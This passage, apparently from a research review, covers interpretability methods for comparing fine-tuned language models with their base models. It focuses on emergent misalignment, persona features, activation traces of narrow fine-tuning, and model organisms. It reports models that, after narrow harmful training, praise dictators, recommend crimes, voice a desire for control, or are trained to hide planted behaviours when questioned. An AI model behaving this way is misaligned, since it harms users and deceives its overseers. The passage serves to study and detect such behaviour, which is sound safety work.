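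Another experiment examined Qwen2.5 without a planted objective, using Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo as the reference group. The part of Qwen's representations that the reference models did not account for contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, media restrictions during unrest and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing this cluster reduced refusals on selected political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed.

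Some of the remainder is what a sparse dictionary fails to capture, rather than anything unique to the new model. Even for the four reference models, the dictionary left 31% to 41% of the variance in activations unexplained. Wu and Che also stress that their finding depends on which models are in the group. If the group had included a model with training closer to Qwen's, the political cluster might have counted as shared.

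Comparing two models can also miss features they share. Qwen's party-alignment feature stood out because Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen with Llama. If they had compared it with the DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the feature might have appeared in the shared part of the dictionary, where a reviewer looking for differences would not have checked.

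## Internal changes behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a hidden security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. The broad effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it.

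Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. A model without refusals helps a user who asks how to rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked only for quick ways to make money, the model listed robbing a bank first.

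The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. Rates from studies that use different questions are therefore not comparable.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

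Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know what connects bad advice on one subject to bad behaviour on all the others. They made fine-tunes of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with matching fine-tunes on correct answers. They then compared the models in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text and nothing from the fine-tunes.
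2. They ran GPT-4o and each fine-tune on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, and ranked every feature by how much its average activation rose: $\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x[f_j^{\text{ft}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[f_j^{\text{base}}(x)]$.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned fine-tunes reduced misalignment.
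4. They read the texts that most activated those ten.

Using one fixed dictionary for both models avoids falsely labelling features as exclusive to one model, as crosscoders can. But this method can only show changes in features that existed before fine-tuning, so it would miss any new ones.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. The increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned fine-tune they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

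Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious. Training on bad car advice amplifies such a character because that makes the advice more likely, but it also amplifies the character's other habits. A reinforcement learning experiment gives this some support. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned too, although a reward carries much less information about a character than thousands of written answers do. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

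The toxic persona feature's activation also rose before tests found any misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad training data, it increased substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. That makes the feature a candidate for monitoring, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that elicited it, and were looking for the effect of a short, narrow fine-tune. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but confirming that those features caused the behaviour still required a test for it.

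A small amount of good data reversed the misalignment. After 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment and leaves more of the original training in place.

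Retraining a misaligned model on safe data may not fix it permanently. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't seem to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

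Bad-advice training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features that weakened most. The one that weakened most of all activates on instructional writing and on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that worked best for this produced little misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

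### The same comparison on open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open-weight chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders released by others. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and separately on good answers about the same subject. They compared the two fine-tunes with each other instead of with the original model, so a feature for medical vocabulary, for example, should rise equally in both and cancel out.

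The harmful data produced misalignment in every case, at rates from 16.67% (Gemma 2 9B on law) to 35% (Gemma 3 27B on medicine). No model trained on good answers exceeded 0.42%. Each figure comes from a single training run and 240 answers to eight questions. The effect may also be less general than it appears here, since Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

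Vetter and colleagues then classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain. Most responded to conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens and had nothing to do with alignment. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in all four models, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Early layers mostly showed changes in features for prompt structure, and late layers showed changes in features for output structure.

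They selected about 30 promising features per model and added each one to the activations of the well-behaved fine-tunes. The table compares the strongest feature's effect with the highest rate that harmful fine-tuning produced in any of the three domains.

| Model | Features tested | Features that produced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
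| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The strongest Gemma 3 feature activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored", much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Other features produced different kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 feature led to a response demanding worship from a united world, and another led to a response prescribing moral rules for men and women.

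### From a rising feature to a cause

These results show that a large shift makes a feature only a candidate cause of misalignment, and that most candidates are irrelevant. Only 25 of the 126 features in the table produced misalignment, even though people had picked them for their suspicious descriptions. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered. Vetter and colleagues also drew 50 random features per model from the same most-shifted group. In the three models they report, these produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the hand-picked features.

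Steering a well-behaved model with a feature can show that the feature produces misalignment, but a fine-tuned model may have become misaligned through a different mechanism. Testing this requires removing the feature from the fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues subtracted the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 from the misaligned versions, but this did not reliably reduce misalignment. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, the one behind the demands for worship, reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three domains.

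The effect of restoring a suppressed feature is harder to interpret. Adding back a feature for the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical version of Llama from 22.92% to 1.67%. Losing the feature may have caused part of the problem, or a strong push towards helpfulness may override almost anything. OpenAI's finding that removing such features does little damage favours the second explanation.

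Vetter and colleagues also tried to raise persona features by fine-tuning on web documents. For each of 23 features that had produced misalignment, they ranked a million documents by how strongly each one activated that feature. Many of the top documents involved villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But when they used such documents to try to induce misalignment in three of the models, the outputs often read like web text instead of answers. Converting the documents into question-and-answer pairs did not help much. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent.

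Vetter and colleagues got a clearer effect by having GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Gemma 3 reached 10.42% with under 10% incoherent answers, against 3.96% for pairs inspired by random documents. Raising a persona feature was therefore not enough. They suggest that fine-tuning has to tie an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain does not do. They could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written phrasing. Nobody outside the developers knows whether the models saw these documents in pretraining.

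### Blocking features during training

If persona features cause the broad behaviour, preventing them from rising during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first let a fine-tune on bad financial advice become misaligned and compared it with the base model at layer 20. From the features that had shifted most, they kept 20 that could both induce misalignment in the base model and repair it in the fine-tune. They then started again from the base model with an extra term in the training loss:

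$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{ft}} - f_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{base}} - f_k^{\text{ft}}\big)^2\Big].$$

$K^+$ contains the selected features that had risen, and $K^-$ contains those that had fallen. If a feature in $K^+$ has strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model, it adds $3^2 = 9$ to the penalty. If its strength in the fine-tuned model is 1 instead, it adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only to movement in the direction associated with misalignment.

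With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, misalignment fell from 40% to 21%. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Using the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model on six other kinds of bad data, including vulnerable code. At an intermediate strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the model remained nearly as good at the narrow task of giving bad advice. This shows that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned.

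The choice of features mattered. Blocking random features, or those that had risen most, reduced emergent misalignment only partly or not at all. This agrees with the steering results in the four open-weight models.

Misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even with a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, so it did not depend on later layers learning to work around the block. When they replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the base model's as it wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, in a form that the 20 blocked features did not capture. They then found other features in that layer that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. A list of features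 from one misaligned fine-tune may therefore miss those that another would use, especially if training discourages the listed features.

Nadaf blocked a broader set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which he found without first making a misaligned model. He had the unmodified model read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a set of four directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped far more than expected by chance, suggesting a small persona subspace shared by all four subjects. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

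This is good evidence that the relevant structure can exist before the harmful training. But the protected model also failed to learn the narrow task, so Nadaf could not tell whether he had removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to portray any bad character. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace may be necessary for this model to learn the behaviour, but not the only way a trained model expresses it.

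The type of intervention also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced misalignment by removing a persona direction. But as Nadaf recounts, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training compensated for the steering.

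### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for a single shared direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned one chat model on several harmful datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tune by subtracting average activations. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one fine-tune's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

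Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that models fine-tuned on different harmful advice also share some of the components that write to such directions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each fine-tune, they ranked the attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, by how much they moved the base model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base model's reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and the remaining misalignment shows that these heads are not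 the whole mechanism.

Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on different data formats and found much less agreement.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
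| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Removing the medical Olmo model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. This increase might partly reflect general disruption to the model, since the comparison has no random direction as a control.

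This rules out a single direction that works for every fine-tune, but the fine-tunes could still share features. A direction computed from average activations combines everything that changed, and most of the strongly shifted features in Vetter and colleagues' models concerned structure, not alignment. Two fine-tunes might therefore strengthen the same villain persona but have different average directions because one learned from code and the other from conversation. The 0.46 for medical advice in two formats fits this explanation. So does BLOCK-EM, which successfully used features found with financial advice to limit misalignment from vulnerable code, although in a smaller model.

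GPT-4o also shows both shared and distinct changes. The toxic persona feature became more active after training on either code or advice, but the code model differed most from the others in its active features and behaviour. It more often mentioned a desire for control, while the advice models more often gave users harmful advice. In GPT-4o at least, several features contribute to misalignment in different proportions.

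Li and colleagues also question whether "persona" is the right description. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts that the base model had represented as similar to the training data. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped prompts and chose the best layer for each combination, so predictions for individual prompts are probably less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

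Li and colleagues argue that distance should not matter if fine-tuning had switched the model to a generally evil character. When they told four of the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma, where more distant prompts drew more harmful answers. The distance effect is stronger evidence against a uniform change of character than against persona features, because a persona feature could activate more strongly on some prompts than on others.

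Most of this evidence comes from low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, low-rank training moved the model towards the misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. In Olmo, the direction from medical advice is almost at right angles to the one from insecure code, so projecting activations onto the medical direction could miss a code fine-tune's misalignment entirely. A reviewer would therefore need reference directions from several data formats and training methods.

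## Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Studies of emergent misalignment compare models on prompts that draw out bad answers, so the researchers already know what kind of behaviour to look for. After a narrow fine-tune, a reviewer can often identify the training topic without such prompts. For example, fine-tuning a chat model only on documents about cakes also changes its activations on text about football or tax law, and part of that change is the same whatever the text. A trace is this constant part of the change.

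*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that simple tools can turn the traces of narrow fine-tuning into words that describe the training data. The researchers, several of whom also worked on the crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues, discovered the traces when they noticed that a single direction dominated the activation differences on unrelated text.

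### The Activation Difference Lens

The researchers call their method the Activation Difference Lens. In one of their test cases, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that present bad baking advice as professional practice. The documents recommend baking cakes at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer and putting the finished cake in the freezer to cool. The researchers trained several chat models on these documents to instil the false beliefs. They then compared each fine-tune with the chat model it had started from, in four steps:

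1. They ran both models on the same 10,000 web texts, which they had not selected for any topic, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
2. At each position $j$, they subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tune's and averaged the result over all the texts $x_i$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_i \big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\big).$$

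3. They converted each of the five mean differences into a list of words.
4. They steered the fine-tune with each mean difference and examined its answers.

Averaging isolates the constant part of the difference. Suppose the difference on text $i$ is $c_j + e_{ij}$, where $c_j$ is the same for every text and $e_{ij}$ varies with the text. If the $e_{ij}$ point in unrelated directions, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks their contribution to about a hundredth of the length of a typical $e_{ij}$ and leaves $c_j$ unchanged. A shift that is hard to see on any single text can therefore dominate the average.

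For the third step, the logit lens works, but a Patchscope, which uses the model itself to interpret a vector, works better. The researchers gave the fine-tune a prompt that repeats arbitrary words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the middle-layer activation with a scaled-up copy of the mean difference. The model's next-token predictions then tend to be words related to whatever the vector represents. Because the words in the prompt can influence the result, they repeated this with two other sets of words and kept only the tokens that ranked highly all three times. A grader model, GPT-5 mini, chose the scale that gave the most coherent list. For a cake model, the list at the first token included "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful".

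In the fourth step, they added the mean difference at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used about the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. The steered answers were much closer to the training documents in topic and style than the unsteered answers were.

In early experiments, the researchers also steered the original chat model this way. It began to write scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts. The trace therefore seems to contain the subject and style of the training data more than the beliefs the fine-tuned model acquired. The crosscoder feature that Kassem and colleagues found for the same false beliefs had a more specific effect: it made the base model endorse baking at 450°F.

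Positions after the first five tokens also contained information about the training, but they were generally less informative. In one cake model, the mean difference at the first token was unlike the others, probably because models use the first token as an "attention sink", a position that receives attention not needed elsewhere, and its activations are unusually large. From the second token onwards, the mean differences pointed in increasingly similar directions.

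Most of what fine-tuning changes does not appear on unrelated text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to play a game in which they give hints about a secret word. Prompts about the game shifted the models' activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. But a reviewer who doesn't know the training topic cannot write prompts about it, so the weaker signal on unrelated text is more useful to them.

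### A test on 33 model organisms

The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best of the first five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training. These shares depend partly on the grader, since three grader models agreed only moderately about which words were relevant. But with all three graders, the mean differences yielded many more relevant words than the average activations of either model alone.

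To test whether the traces were useful in an audit, the researchers had an agent based on GPT-5 investigate each organism and describe the aim of its training. GPT-5 mini then compared the description with the truth and graded it from 1 to 5. A 1 means the description contained no correct information. The table shows what the agent needed for a 2 and for a 5.

| Type of organism | Number | Grade 2 | Grade 5 |
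|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, from synthetic documents | 20 | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in outline and at least 25% exactly |
| Emergent misalignment, from harmful advice | 6 | The rough topic of the advice | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| Love of cats, from number sequences | 1 | Something about animals | Love of a specific animal |
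| Hints about a secret word | 6 | A guess loosely related to the word | The word and the guessing game |

For a cake model, an answer such as "cooking" would probably score 2. To score 4, an answer must describe about two of the seven false tips in general terms, or one of them exactly.

The agent received the top 20 words for each position from both the Patchscope and the logit lens, along with one steered and one ordinary answer to each of the 20 requests. It could also query the organism and its base model a limited number of times. A "black-box" agent could query both models too, but received only the ordinary answers. Each agent investigated every organism five times.

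| Agent | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that saw the traces but could not query the model did better than one given fifty queries without the traces. However, the 91% figure depends on a lenient standard. In most cases the agent identified the broad aim of the training but few of its details, which is consistent with the steering results.

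Results also varied by type of organism. The agent worked out from the traces alone that one model had learned a preference for cats, although its training data consisted only of numbers. It recognised harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The black-box agent did very well on the guessing-game models, which reveal the game when questioned, so the traces were less needed there.

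The result also held with a weaker version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering. The agent with traces and five queries scored at least 2 on 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the black-box agent with fifty queries. The training method made little difference, though training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace than low-rank fine-tuning. In one Gemma 3 1B model with all its weights trained, words about the training topic could be read from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's.

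An auditor may not have the chat model that was fine-tuned, so the researchers also compared false-fact organisms with the corresponding pretrained models. The difference then included all of chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens of text on one subject had left a clearer trace in the average activation than the developer's entire post-training. This makes the trace easy to find, but suggests that these organisms poorly represent ordinary post-training.

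### The overfitting account

The researchers suspect that traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so a model can predict the documents better by always representing "baking", even before it reads the first word. The dataset contains no text on other subjects, where doing this would make predictions worse. If the researchers are right, removing the trace should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text.

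To test this, they ran the fine-tune and the base model on the same text and replaced only the part of the fine-tune's activation that lies along the trace:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

$P$ keeps the component of a vector along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. They made this replacement at every token and measured the change in loss, where a higher loss means worse predictions. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with 64 directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. Each was the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, since a purely random vector might point in a direction the model never uses.

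The results are averages over three false-fact organisms for each of three small models. On the training documents, removing the trace raised the loss in all three models, and by much more than removing the comparison directions did. On unrelated web text, removing the trace lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account predicts.

In Gemma 3 1B, removing the trace raised the loss on unrelated text slightly, by about as much as the comparison directions did. The researchers think that this fine-tune had moved so far from its base model that copying activations along any direction disrupted it. The comparison directions did have larger effects in Gemma than in the other two models. The Gemma result therefore doesn't show whether removing the trace has a benefit, because the disruption could hide a small one.

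The test shows that the trace improves predictions on the training documents and, in two of the three models, worsens them on other text. But the test's baking documents were the ones used in training, and a constant assumption about baking should also help a model predict new documents about baking. The result could therefore reflect specialisation in the subject as easily as overfitting in the strict sense, where a model learns the peculiarities of particular examples. A test on unseen cake documents could help to separate the two.

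The researchers also tried to prevent the trace by removing its directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This weakened the trace only modestly and made the agent's task harder in just one of three models. Fine-tuning had apparently encoded much of the same information in other directions, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked features for misalignment.

### Mixed training data and ordinary fine-tuning

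If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text. They trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on each mixture and measured how strongly each model treated the false facts as true.

- **1:0.1 (4,000 added texts).** The trace weakened substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the baselines, but the model also believed the false facts less.
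- **1:1 (40,000 added texts).** No agent achieved an average grade above 2 on any of the three models.
- **1:2 (80,000 added texts).** Steering with the mean difference had almost no effect, although a few relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

Qwen and Gemma lost less of their false beliefs than Llama, so mixing can hide much of the trace while leaving most of the planted behaviour in place. Some of the trace remains, however. In the 1:2 models, replacing activations along the mean difference still raised the loss on the false-fact documents, by about half as much as in the unmixed models. Other methods may be more sensitive to what remains, since at every ratio they tested, Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words by comparing logits.

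Mixing was less effective on models with emergent misalignment. Adding ordinary chat data to the harmful financial, medical and sports advice weakened the traces, but the agent that used them still did better than the black-box agent with fifty queries. The models also remained misaligned, so emergent misalignment is not just a side effect of training on a single subject.

Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. In three pairs of pretrained and chat models, the mean differences gave no more relevant words than the baselines, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. There, the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis", which may or may not reflect chat training.

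This does not mean that chat tuning changes activations less. Chat tuning covers thousands of kinds of request, so no single word is as obvious a sign of it as "cake" is of training on cake recipes. The researchers also lacked the developers' training data and used a public instruction dataset instead. And much of the change from chat tuning occurs at template tokens, which web text does not contain.

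Some real fine-tunes fall between these cases. The researchers examined three versions of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that others had trained on questions about biomedical, food or satellite images. The traces were almost absent, yet an agent that saw them and made no queries to the models clearly outperformed the black-box agent with fifty queries. Allowing the first agent five queries removed most of this advantage. It could not send images, so it often described imaginary ones to the models and forgot what it had already worked out.

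### How realistic model organisms are

Researchers use model organisms to test diffing methods because they know what they planted and can check whether a method finds it. If the organism has a strong trace, a method can pass the test by detecting the subject of the training data. The same method might fail on a behaviour that arose during broad post-training. This affects some of the evidence for crosscoders, because Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes included organisms with false beliefs about baking, organisms that give harmful financial advice and organisms that prefer cats, and all three types have readable traces.

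Vetter and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment is less exposed to this problem because it compares models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice, which should largely cancel any trace of the advice's subject matter. A trace of the harmful tone could remain, but that is closer to what they were looking for.

The researchers who found the traces still think model organisms are useful. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, and expect more realistic organisms to provide harder and better tests. Later work supports making organisms more realistic but raises doubts about using mixing to do so.

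In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each. They used seven training methods to plant false baking facts, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, an organism might seem harder to interpret only because it had learned the quirk less well, as may have happened with Llama in the mixing experiment.

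One of their main tests used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens, which is closer to the original method, more often revealed less in the mixed organisms, though many of its scores were too low to interpret. Mixing may therefore make a trace harder to detect with some methods but not with others.

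Two other approaches more consistently made the quirks harder to find. In the first, Szablewski and colleagues inserted the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original post-training, instead of adding a separate fine-tune at the end. These organisms were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering. In the second, they trained a clean model of a different architecture on answers generated by an organism. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these "students", compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. This may be because the students were trained only on the organism's answers, which were ordinary apart from the quirk, and not on the unusual documents that produced it.

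Narrow fine-tuning does not always leave a readable trace, even without these precautions. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used the Activation Difference Lens to score how natural an organism's activations are, where 100% means no word reveals the training aim. Cake organisms trained on synthetic documents scored about 75% to 78%. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. These organisms scored at least 98.9% without any mixing.

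The overfitting account may explain the difference. The cake organisms were trained to predict every word of their documents, so a constant assumption about baking helped throughout. The medical organisms were trained only to choose an answer, not to predict the medical text in the question, so a constant assumption about medicine would have helped little.

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it can make an organism unrealistic in other ways. After mixing, 11.1% of the medical organisms' written reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. They suggest instead moving the organism's weights part of the way back towards the base model's. In one organism, moving the weights 20% of the way back left the bias about as frequent as before.

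Unrealistic organisms do not always make interpretability methods look better. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour may damage a model in ways its makers do not notice. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 19 organisms with the three quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*. They found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. The pattern was less consistent in their medical organisms. The lens they used on those revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

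It is therefore risky to judge a diffing method on model organisms that were all built the same way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more varied set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models were trained using several methods, and were also trained not to confess when asked. But as Szablewski and colleagues point out, models trained in different ways to have the same behaviour were not matched for how strongly they show it. If a diffing method does better on one of these models than another, the training may have left a clearer internal sign, or the model may misbehave more often.

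## Whether looking inside finds more than comparing outputs

A model's internals affect its users only through what it writes. If comparing two models' outputs reveals the same differences as comparing their activations, a reviewer would not need to train feature dictionaries and often would not need the weights. An open-ended comparison of outputs can also reveal unexpected changes, so the argument that standard evaluations miss them, which Anthropic also makes, does not show that a reviewer needs to compare activations.

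"Outputs" can mean either sampled answers, which anyone with API access can collect, or the full probability distributions from which those answers are sampled. Comparing distributions requires "graybox" access, Kocher and colleagues' term for access to the logits but not the internals.

Output distributions contain much more information than sampled answers. In one of Kocher and colleagues' cake models, fine-tuning raised the logit for "cake" by an average of 2.94 on ordinary web text. That multiplies the token's odds against an unchanged token by $e^{2.94} \approx 19$, so a probability of one in a million would become about 19 in a million. A reviewer reading sampled answers would almost certainly miss this, but one comparing logits would see it in nearly every context. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which tests whether developers trained on private documents, uses log-probabilities because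 measuring such weak effects by counting answers would take many repeated samples per question.

### Comparing sampled answers

Kempf and colleagues compared a method based on a language model with one based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods used only the answers that the two models being compared gave to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, so the study did not test internals against outputs, even though one method used an autoencoder.

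In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The second method passes the prompts and answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. It then uses an autoencoder to find features in the reader that activate on more of one model's answers than the other's, and turns these features into hypotheses. The autoencoder therefore describes the text without using the activations of the models being compared.

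To test whether the hypotheses generalised, Kempf and colleagues used answers to 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis, a judge model decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. If the hypothesis named the right model $n_+$ times and the wrong one $n_-$ times out of $n$, then

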